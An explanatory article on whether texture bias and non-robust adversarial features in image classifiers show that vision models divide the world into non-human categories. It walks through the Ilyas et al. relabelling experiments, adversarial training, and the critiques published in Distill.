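# Non-robust and texture-based features as evidence that vision models have non-human ontologies

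## What it means to say a vision model has a non-human ontology

A vision model is a computer program that makes judgements about images, most often by naming the object in the picture. The leading ones are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Their answers on ordinary photographs mostly agree with people's, but two lines of research suggest that they reach those answers differently. Some networks rely on surface texture where people rely on shape, and many change their answer when someone alters an image in a way that people do not notice. Some researchers, philosophers and writers on AI alignment (the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend) have drawn the broader conclusion that a vision model has a non-human ontology, meaning that it divides the visible world into categories unlike ours. On this view,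 what the model knows may be hard or even impossible to put into human terms.

### How an image classifier learns

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers. *Convolutional Neural Networks II* (Xiang, 2025) describes a network that takes these numbers and outputs 1,000 probabilities, one for each category of ImageNet, a collection with 1.2 million training photographs. The category with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. Many experiments use a smaller collection, CIFAR-10, which has ten categories and images of only 3,072 numbers each.

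A vision model has layers of simple units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes on the result. Training sets the weights using a measure of error called the loss. Course notes from Duke University base this measure on probabilities, so that a good classifier gives the correct label a score near 1 and the others scores near 0. A count of wrong answers would work badly because a slight change to one weight usually leaves the count the same, which doesn't show whether to raise or lower the weight. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is about 0.05 when that probability is 95% and about 3 when it is 5%. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would lower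 the average loss on a batch of images, makes the changes, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Nothing in the training procedure specifies how a person would recognise the object. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to the correct labels have the same loss, even if they use different features to identify the object.

### Features and internal representations

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function from an image to a number. This deliberately broad definition covers a function that measures how furry an image looks as well as one that adds up the pixel values with an arbitrary pattern of plus and minus signs. A feature is useful if its value correlates with the correct label across the data. In the paper's simplified two-class model, the classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds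 up the results and picks a class by the sign of the total. Training leads the classifier to use any useful feature that lowers the loss. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts the label equally well.

A network's features are found in its internal representation, the values that the units of a layer take when the network processes an image. Each unit in the last layer before the output computes one number from the image, and the output layer takes a weighted combination of these numbers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave an early reason to doubt that each unit stands for one recognisable thing. The images that most activated a random combination of units looked as coherent as those that most activated a single unit. The information seems to lie in the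 layer as a whole, so going through the units one by one would not produce a list of the model's concepts.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The same paper gave adversarial examples their name. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows two pictures of a panda that look the same to the eye, but the network labels the first correctly and gives the second a different label. To make such an image, an attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) count an attack as successful if the network's most probable label for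 the altered image is wrong and the alteration stays within a fixed limit. For CIFAR-10, the usual limit is a change of 8/255 of the range in any pixel value.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how such a small change can matter. A simple classifier might multiply each pixel value by a weight and add up the results. If an attacker moves every value by the permitted amount in whichever direction raises the total, the small effects accumulate. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values and a limit of 8/255 on each change, the total rises by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, times the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically shift the total by less than twice the size of a weight if the weights are roughly equal in size. This is why a calculated change does far more harm than ordinary noise.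 Neural networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same attack to work.

Adversarial training is the main defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a problem with one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

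Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss, δ an alteration and S the set of alterations within the limit. The inner part searches S for the alteration that raises the loss most. In practice, the program takes several small steps that raise the loss, and pulls the image back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it. The outer part updates the weights on the altered images, with their original labels. The old alterations were computed for the old weights, so the program computes new ones for the next round.

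If an adversary can reverse a useful feature's correlation with the label by a change within the limit, adversarial training pushes the network to stop relying on that feature. Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust, and the ones that stay useful under attack robust. The training protects only against changes in S. Mądry and colleagues meant S to capture which images look alike to people, and they acknowledged that a cap on each pixel's change was only a first attempt at that. An adversarially trained network may therefore still rely on features no person would use, as long as small changes do not disrupt them.

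### Ontology, and three grades of difference

An ontology is the set of categories and variables in which a person or a model represents the world. Two ontologies can have no variables in common and still be easy to translate, as an example from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A person's picture has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The system's picture might instead have one variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. Translating the system's picture into the person's only requires searching the points for the diamond and looking up which of the person's options covers that place.

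People choose the output labels for image classifiers, so a network trained on ImageNet has human categories such as "tabby cat". Calling its ontology non-human must therefore mean either that it sorts images by internal features people don't use, or that it labels different images "cat" than people would. Salvatore and colleagues take the second approach and define a network's concept of a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with high confidence, usually above 90%. Most of the other evidence concerns the internal features.

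Differences in features come in three grades, which people writing on the subject do not always keep apart.

1. Different weights. The model and the person use the same features but trust them to different degrees. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Anyone can see both. A network that answers "elephant" has gone by the skin, and that one sentence is the whole translation.
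2. Hidden but describable. Suppose that every photograph of a truck in some dataset had passed through the same editing software, which left a faint regular grid. A network could use the grid to recognise trucks. Nobody would notice it, but an engineer who turned up the contrast could explain it in a line.
3. No short description. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a very simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then computed the alteration that damages it most. The result is a pattern of pluses and minuses, one for each of 784 pixels, and a person looking at it does not readily recognise anything to do with 3s and 7s.

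In one sense, the digit pattern can be described. One could read out all 784 signs, or say that it is what you get when you fit a linear classifier to these digits. But it has no description in terms of strokes, loops, or whatever else people use to tell digits apart. "No short description" is therefore always relative to a vocabulary and a tolerance for length, and a richer vocabulary can move a feature out of this grade. That makes it risky to infer that nobody could describe a feature just because we fail to describe it today.

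### Where the evidence came from

Until 2018, many researchers believed that convolutional neural networks (CNNs, then the standard design for image recognition) combine edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and parts into whole objects. That year, Geirhos and colleagues called this the shape hypothesis and contrasted it with a texture hypothesis, that CNNs rely mainly on texture. They used "texture" to mean an image region whose statistics are the same from place to place, like fur or brickwork. They tested people and CNNs on images that had the shape of one class and the texture of another, and concluded that people and CNNs use "fundamentally different classification strategies".

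The work on non-robust features followed in 2019. Researchers had tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations caused by high-dimensional spaces or statistical flukes in the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues had compared classifiers to a Potemkin village and wrote that they are "not learning the true underlying concepts". Ilyas and colleagues proposed instead that the networks had learned real features that predict the label well but that people find incomprehensible. Buckner's *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) brought the proposal to philosophers, describing the features as "predictively useful, though inscrutable to humans". If the Potemkin reading is right, adversarial examples expose a poor grasp of our categories. For them to suggest that the model has categories of its own, it must have picked up a genuine pattern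 that we miss.

Alignment writers had a practical reason to take an interest in non-human ontologies. In the vault example, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a thief might tamper with the camera, and the system might represent that fact internally while the screen shows a diamond in its place. The people in charge can't use that knowledge unless the system can report it. ARC identified the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Fort (2024), in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision*, treats adversarial examples as a small version of the whole alignment problem, since in both cases people try to convey to a machine a function that exists only in their heads. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, thinks they matter mainly as a sign of how poorly we understand the systems we build.

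These writers differ widely on how alien they expect AI systems to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, has called AI thinking "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, quotes the remark and mostly disagrees with it, but gives Yudkowsky's view a 10–20% chance of being basically correct. Wentworth favours the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different learners converge on much the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* points to networks in which a single neuron, or a single direction among a few neurons, tracks trees.

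In his reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky expects some overlap with human concepts where a system only predicts the natural world, and much less where a concept depends on the system's own workings, as "easy to understand" does. Dogs and trucks belong to the first group. Alien categories in a vision model would therefore be striking evidence for his view, but we would learn little from human-like ones about the concepts that worry him most.

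In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts that image models classify in somewhat non-human ways but replies that they may still be reliable enough for real use. That seems fair as a claim about behaviour, but it does not help someone who needs to know what information the model encodes.

### The argument

The argument seldom appears in one piece. Assembled from these sources, it runs as follows.

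1. (Reliance) Vision networks rely on features that people do not rely on.
2. (Regularity) These features are real regularities in the data, and not accidents of training.
3. (Opacity) People cannot perceive or describe them.
4. (Persistence) The reliance continues in more capable models.
5. (Concepts) A difference in the features relied on is a difference in concepts.

Conclusion: the model's ontology is non-human.

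Further step: translating what the model knows into human terms is costly.

The argument works only if the same features satisfy Reliance, Regularity and Opacity. Texture is clearly a regularity of the visible world, but it fails Opacity because people can see textures such as fur. Non-robust features are much better candidates for Opacity, but critics dispute their Regularity. Using texture to establish Reliance and invisible pixel patterns to establish Opacity doesn't support the argument, because the evidence concerns different features.

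Persistence is a requirement because the early studies used old networks. Geirhos and colleagues tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all designs from 2015 or earlier. If the peculiarity fades as models improve, it is a property of those designs and not of machine vision in general.

The premise about concepts is different, because experiments on networks alone could not settle it. Suppose one birdwatcher recognizes robins by their song and another by their red breast. They rely on different features, but it would be odd to say they have different concepts of a robin, because they agree about which birds are robins and each would accept the other's evidence. A defender of the premise has to explain why the difference between a network and a person is unlike the difference between these birdwatchers. One possible answer is that the network's category covers different things from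 ours, which Salvatore and colleagues' definition would let one check.

A non-human ontology does not by itself make a model's features hard to translate into human terms, as the vault example showed. The inference from one to the other is most plausible for features with no short description, less plausible for hidden features that an engineer could explain, and hardly plausible where the model only weighs familiar features differently. Ilyas and colleagues give it some support by arguing that methods that make a network's decisions look sensible to people can do so by hiding features the network uses. If that is right, people cannot simply add a faithful and readable explanation to a finished model, and anyone who wants one has to change how the model learns.

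## Non-robust features: the definition and the experiments

The argument for a non-human ontology requires features that networks rely on and that are real regularities in the data. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues looked for such features. They defined non-robust features mathematically, then built altered training sets to find out what a network can learn from those features alone. Most surprisingly, a network trained on pictures with seemingly wrong labels classified ordinary photographs fairly well.

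### Useful features and robust features

The definitions assume two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues first shift and scale every feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over all the images. Otherwise anyone could make a feature look more useful by multiplying it by ten. A feature f is ρ-useful, for a positive number ρ, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ \geq\ \rho$$

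The expectation averages y·f(x) over images x and their labels y. This product is positive when the feature's sign agrees with the label, so a high average means the feature usually points to the right class. A feature that usually points to the wrong class is just as informative, and flipping its sign makes it useful.

For robustness, S is again the set of alterations within the attacker's limit. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if

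$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta\in S}\ y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ \geq\ \gamma$$

Here "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach on each image. If the average of these lowest values is positive, the feature is robust. A useful, non-robust feature fails the test for every γ ≥ 0 because the attacker can push its average below zero, making it evidence for the wrong class.

Ordinary training does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, because its loss does not depend on what happens under attack. When both classes are equally common, the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is minus the sum of each feature's weight times its usefulness, ρ. Increasing a feature's weight therefore lowers the loss in proportion to ρ, regardless of the feature's usefulness under attack, γ.

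### A worked example

Suppose a classifier receives only two numbers per image, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.2. Feature 1 has mean y and standard deviation 1, so it is a strong but noisy signal. Feature 2 has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.02, so it is faint but very reliable. Both are normally distributed, with independent noise.

The best linear classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. The weights are 1/1² = 1 for feature 1 and 0.1/0.02² = 250 for feature 2. On an image with y = +1, the average score is 1 × 1 + 250 × 0.1 = 26, with a standard deviation of about 5.1. The score almost never falls below zero, so accuracy is near 100%.

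The attacker shifts feature 2 by 0.2 against the label, from an average of 0.1 to −0.1. The average score becomes 1 − 25 = −24, which flips almost every answer. A classifier that used feature 1 alone would get 84% right without the attack, and shifting feature 1 by the same 0.2 would lower that only to 79%.

The definitions apply to features with unit variance over the two classes together. This variance includes the gap between the classes, so before rescaling it is 1 + 1 = 2 for feature 1 and 0.01 + 0.0004 = 0.0104 for feature 2. We therefore divide feature 1 by about 1.41 and feature 2 by about 0.102.

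| | Usefulness | Usefulness after the worst shift of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1/1.41 = 0.71 | 0.8/1.41 = 0.57 |
| Feature 2 | 0.1/0.102 = 0.98 | −0.1/0.102 = −0.98 |

Feature 1 is robust and feature 2 is not, but feature 2 is more useful, so ordinary training gives it more weight. Adversarial training would give feature 2 no weight, which would lower accuracy on unaltered images from near 100% to 84%. The drop is smaller in real networks. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about four and a half percentage points.

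A network can learn mainly non-robust features even when each one is weaker than the robust ones. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, studied images made of patches, where a few patches hold a strong robust feature (such as a cat's ears) and many hold a weak non-robust one. They proved that ordinary training of a two-layer network on such data mainly learns the non-robust features. In one of their simulations, each image had one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1. Early in training, how fast the network learns each kind of feature depends on the sum of the cubed strengths of its patches. This sum is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one, so the network learns the non-robust feature faster. Once that feature is enough to classify the training images, the loss is close to zero, and further training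 does little to teach the network the robust feature.

Adversarial training in the same simulation began the same way, but the attacker could change a patch by up to 1.2, which was enough to cancel a non-robust patch but not the robust one. After about 150 passes through the data, learning of the non-robust feature stalled and the robust feature began to take over. The proof assumes that real images also have a few strong patches and many weak ones, which is plausible for photographs but not shown.

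In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) fixed in advance which features were robust. A small network was trained to compress 100 numbers into 20 and then reconstruct them. Elimadi made 30 of the numbers large (robust) and 70 small (non-robust). After adversarial training, the network dropped exactly those 70 in every setting, even where an ordinarily trained network kept all 100. Since "non-robust" meant "small" here, the result confirms the mechanism but is not evidence about photographs.

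### Filtering a training set through a robust network

Because nobody can list the features of a real photograph and delete the non-robust ones, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They treated the values in its last layer before the output as its features, and tried to make a training set in which only those features would predict the label.

They built this robustified set one image at a time. For a photograph x with label y, they picked another training photograph at random, without regard to its label. Then they adjusted the pixels of that second photograph, over 1,000 small steps, until the robust network's last layer responded to it almost as it did to x:

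$$\min_{x_r}\ \lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2$$

Here g maps an image to its last-layer values, and x_r is the image being adjusted. Ilyas and colleagues added the finished x_r to the new set with the label y. The random starting point matters because anything the adjustment leaves unchanged comes from an unrelated photograph and so should not help predict y. The method assumes that the adjustment does not change other features, which Ilyas and colleagues could not guarantee.

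As a control, they repeated the procedure with a normally trained network as the filter. They called the result the non-robust set. Its images mostly look like the random photographs the procedure started from, rather than the images whose labels they carry.

They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs. These tests limit the length of each attack, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 0.009, or two to three steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

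| Training set and method | No attack | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original photographs, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robustified set, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust set, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the robustified set withstood many of the attacks, although its training included no adversarial examples. This was also true when the network's design differed from the filter's, so the images did not simply encode the filter's weights. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) concludes that no ingredient of standard training, such as the optimiser or the network design, produces vulnerability on every dataset. It adds that the data need not be the only cause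 either, because some designs may be unable to learn a given non-robust feature.

The robustified images still seem to contain non-robust features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a cap on the change to each pixel value. Under a cap of 3/255, the network trained on the robustified set got 42.2% right, compared with 3.7% for ordinary training on the original photographs and 83.2% for adversarial training. At 8/255, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network got 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues then used the network trained on the robustified set as a filter. The resulting images looked like those of the non-robust set, which suggests that the network had gone back to using non-robust features.

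### Training on the wrong labels

The filtering experiment shows that taking non-robust features away makes a network more robust. It does not show that those features are enough to recognise anything. For that, Ilyas and colleagues needed a training set in which non-robust features were the only useful guide to the label, and they made it out of adversarial examples:

1. Train a classifier on the original photographs in the ordinary way.
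2. Choose a target label for each photograph. In one version the target is random. In the other it is deterministic, and each class always gets the next class in the list as its target, so that in CIFAR-10 every cat becomes a "deer" and every dog a "frog".
3. Alter the photograph, within a length of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, to make the classifier give it the target label.
4. Store the altered photograph with the target label.
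5. Train a new network on the stored images, and test it on unaltered test photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled. The altered cat image still looks like a cat, but its label is "deer". Only the faint alteration links the image to its label.

Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. Random guessing would get 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet.

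| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Engstrom and colleagues explain the result by comparing two possible worlds. In World 1, adversarial examples work because the classifier is sensitive to some direction in the space of images that is unrelated to the classes in new photographs. A network trained on the altered images would learn the same sensitivity and do no better than chance on real photographs. In World 2, the alteration that makes a classifier label an image as a deer adds a feature that real photographs of deer also contain. The test accuracies fit World 2, in which a new network can learn that feature from altered photographs of cats and then use it to recognise deer.

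To check that the result did not depend on one much-used test set, Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs. The networks scored 55% with random targets and 44% with deterministic ones. When Crawford and colleagues replicated the experiment on CIFAR-10, they got 62.0% and 33.4%. The effect is reproducible, though critics have asked whether the patterns belong to the photographs or to the networks that generated the alterations.

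### Why the deterministic targets matter more

The random-target network scores higher, but the deterministic version is the stronger evidence, because an attack can also change robust features slightly and a network might learn from that change.

Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can move by 0.1. With random targets, the feature starts out unrelated to the new label. The attack then moves it to 1.1 for cats labelled "cat", 0.9 for cats labelled "dog", −0.9 for dogs labelled "cat" and −1.1 for dogs labelled "dog". If "cat" is coded as +1 and "dog" as −1, the average of feature times label is now 0.1. This correlation is weak, but it has the same sign as in real images, so a network could learn it and do well on real cats and dogs without any non-robust feature. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage*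 that this happens to some extent. Goh found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy that a network reached after training with random targets.

With deterministic targets, the leak cannot help a network classify real photographs. Every cat has the label "dog" and a feature value of 0.9, and every dog has the label "cat" and a value of −0.9, so the average of feature times label is −0.9. A network that relied on this feature would learn to label cat-like images "dog" and would misclassify real photographs.

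So the two kinds of feature lead to different labels at test time. A network that had learned only what people can see in the training images would label every test cat a "deer" and score close to zero. The actual network gave the correct label to 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs and the shifted label to only 16.2%. Ilyas and colleagues also built a version of the deterministic set using an adversarially trained classifier in step 1, which is much harder to fool with small alterations. A network trained on this version gave the correct label only 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5%, as one would expect if the alterations had carried little information about the target.

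The deterministic version also rules out an explanation that the formal definition allows. Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) pointed out that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although all of its usefulness comes from the robust part. One example is the sum of feature 1 from the worked example and 100 times a pixel value that is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The sum still correlates with the label, but an attacker who moves the pixel by 0.2 shifts the sum by 20 and reverses it. An attack on such a mixture would change only the noise, so the robust part would still go with the wrong label in the deterministic set, and the network would fail on real photographs. The actual network did not fail, so such mixtures cannot explain the result.

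I would not read the 43.7% and 16.2% as a measure of how heavily ordinary classifiers lean on non-robust features.

 

The attack in step 3 strengthens the non-robust features until the classifier assigns high confidence to the target class, so these features are probably clearer in the relabelled images than in natural photographs. The experiment still shows that such features are enough for recognition well above chance, and that a network will use them even when visible features also predict the training labels.

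### Why adversarial examples transfer

An adversarial example computed for one network often fools another that has a different design or was trained on different photographs. Researchers call this transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. Ilyas and colleagues object that linearity is not enough to explain it, because some adversarial examples violate linearity and less linear classifiers are no more robust. They propose that networks trained on the same kind of data tend to learn similar non-robust features, so an alteration that reverses such a feature for one network also reverses it for the others.

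A design that learns well from images altered to fool a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, must therefore be good at picking up the ResNet-50's non-robust features. After normal training, it should also be easy to fool with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the deterministic set and found that adversarial examples transferred more often to those with higher test accuracy. Five designs is a small sample, but later work tested the link more directly.

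Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples designed not to transfer between networks. The attack pushes one network towards the target label while holding a group of similar networks to the original label. If transfer comes from shared useful features, a new network should learn nothing from these alterations, as Nakkiran found. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the test, accuracy fell to about chance level, from 62.0% to 11.3% with random targets and from 33.4% to 7.8% with deterministic ones.

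The same experiment shows that some adversarial examples are bugs, quirks of a single network with no counterpart in the data. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to rule it out. They claim that fixing every bug would still leave the adversarial examples that exploit useful features.

Recent results complicate this account. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made with adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made with ordinary ones, and transfer best to other adversarially trained networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares where in an image different classifiers are sensitive to attack. It finds consistently positive similarity between adversarially trained classifiers and near-zero similarity for any pair that includes an ordinarily trained one. Adversarial examples also transfer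 better between adversarially trained classifiers than between the other pairs.

Networks probably share robust features more fully than non-robust ones, so attacks on robust features transfer better. If shared non-robust features were the main source of transfer, we would expect transfer to be strongest between ordinary networks, which use those features most. This interpretation is consistent with the relabelling experiments, which show directly that a second network can learn the features the first one used. But it weakens the idea that all ordinary networks learn the same set of non-robust features.

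### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also proved three theorems about a simplified problem in which the two classes are Gaussian clouds of points with the same shape, centred at μ and −μ. The two-feature example above is a case of this problem, with μ = (1, 0.1) and variances of 1 and 0.0004.

The theorems depend on a mismatch between how the attacker's limit and the classifier measure distance. The limit is on ordinary length, so a shift of 0.2 uses up the same amount of it in any direction. The classifier in effect measures distance in standard deviations, as the data warrant. A shift of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation along feature 1 but ten standard deviations along feature 2. A non-robust feature is a direction in which a shift that is small in ordinary length is large in standard deviations.

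The first theorem puts a number on the damage. Let s₁, …, s_d be the variances of the data in d directions, and let C be the price the attacker pays for a larger alteration, which must exceed 1 divided by the smallest variance. The attack then raises the loss by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(1+\frac{1}{C s_i-1}\right)^2-\ d$$

For a given total variance, this increase is smallest when the variances are all equal, which makes the two measures of distance proportional. With C = 5,000, the increase in the two-feature example is about 3.0. It would be about 0.002 if the same total variance were spread evenly over the two features.

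The second theorem describes what adversarial training does about the mismatch. The learned centres stay the same, but the learned variance in each direction grows from s to

$$s_r=\frac{s}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda}+\frac{s^2}{4}}$$

where λ gets smaller as the attacker's budget gets larger. Take a budget that allows alterations with a typical length of about 0.018, for which 1/λ is 0.0007. The learned standard deviation of feature 2 then rises from 0.02 to 0.038, and its weight in the classifier drops from 250 to about 68. The weight of feature 1 hardly moves. Adversarial training thus makes the classifier treat faint, reliable features as noisier than they are, and Ilyas and colleagues compare this to imposing a prior belief about which features to trust.

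The third theorem concerns the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image most affects the classifier's score. For the least favourable class centres, adversarial training brings this direction closer to the line between the two centres. In the two-feature example, the ordinary classifier's gradient is at 84 degrees to that line, so the most effective change looks almost nothing like the difference between typical members of the two classes. For a classifier that uses only feature 1, the angle is 6 degrees. This closer alignment may be why the gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to look more meaningful to people.

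However, results on Gaussian data can be misleading. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that on a simple Gaussian problem, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even when an arbitrarily strong attacker has altered its training data so that almost every example is effectively mislabelled. This does not happen on CIFAR-10. Li and Li add that in some Gaussian settings ordinary training already produces a robust classifier, which is not how real networks behave. The theorems are best read as a precise description of what a non-robust feature could be, while the evidence that photographs contain such features comes from the relabelled training sets.

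### A "human" phenomenon

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally human phenomenon". A classifier trained in the ordinary way does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones. The distinction depends partly on the limit on alterations, which people chose to match what looks the same to them. In the worked example, feature 2 is non-robust at a limit of 0.2, but at 0.05 it would keep a usefulness of 0.49 under attack and count as robust. It becomes non-robust only when the limit passes 0.1.

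The experiments are good evidence that networks can rely on features that people do not use, and that these features predict the labels of new photographs. They therefore support both Reliance and Regularity with the same features.

The definition of a non-robust feature does not imply that humans cannot understand it, although the paper's abstract calls such features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". For instance, the editing-software grid on truck photographs would be non-robust, because it is useful and a tiny alteration could erase it, but it is easy to describe. The relabelling experiments show that there are many non-robust features but do not isolate any of them, so we cannot tell from them how many resemble the grid and how many have no short description.

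## Whether non-robust features belong to the data or to the network

Ilyas and colleagues concluded from the relabelling experiment that a faint alteration towards "deer" contains patterns also found in real photographs of deer. If they are right, non-robust features satisfy Regularity, the premise that the features are real regularities in the data. Critics have suggested instead that visible features might have leaked into the alterations, that the patterns might exist only for networks trained to classify, or that the whole effect might come from how networks pack information into a limited number of units.

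### The Distill exchange

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published a set of comments on the paper, with replies from its authors. In one comment, Goh measured how far robust features leak into the relabelled images. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten class scores as features. One can calculate exactly how far an attack can move a linear score, so Goh could prove that these features were robust. He then trained a second linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only those ten scores. It classified 23.5% of real test photographs correctly after training on the random-target set, compared with 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the deterministic set.

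The leak may be larger than Goh's comparison suggests. Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report that figure for Restricted ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, which Goh used, their random-target network scored 63.3%, so robust features could account for more than a third of its accuracy. A deep network could probably extract more from robust features than a linear classifier does. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had built the deterministic set partly because of this concern about leakage, and Goh agreed that the results on that set are more secure.

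In another comment, Goh tried to construct a useful, non-robust feature. A linear feature multiplies the pixel values by a list of weights a and adds up the results. Its usefulness after an attack of length ε is

$$\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)]-\epsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data. The attack therefore does most damage along directions in which photographs hardly vary. Goh split the trucks and frogs of CIFAR-10 into directions of this kind and found that the fragile ones were also nearly useless. Many of them together can still be useful. Suppose that 100 independent directions each correlate with the label at only 0.1 and have a standard deviation of 0.02. Their sum correlates with the label at about 0.71, and an attack of length 0.05 lowers that to about −1.1. Such a feature would be hard to describe, because it is just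 a hundred faint tendencies added together.

Nakkiran objected to the definition of non-robust features. We can make any robust feature non-robust by changing its values only on images that no camera would produce, such as photographs with one particular faint speckle. The new function agrees with the old one on every real photograph, so it is just as useful, but an attacker can ruin it by adding the speckle. By this reasoning every dataset has useful, non-robust features, so finding that a dataset has some teaches us nothing about it. The objection seems correct about the definition, but it does not undermine the relabelling experiment, because nothing would make a new network with fresh random weights respond to an arbitrary speckle as the first network did.

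Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile pattern to learn. Its images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a classifier that uses overall brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

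In the comment's best-known experiment, Nakkiran repeats the deterministic relabelling with adversarial examples designed not to fool other networks. In the table, "correct" is the share of real test photographs that the new network labels correctly, and "shifted" is the share it labels as the next class.

| Attack used to make the training set | Fools another network | Correct | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
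| Ordinary, cap on each pixel | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, cap on each pixel | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, cap on length | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, cap on length | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

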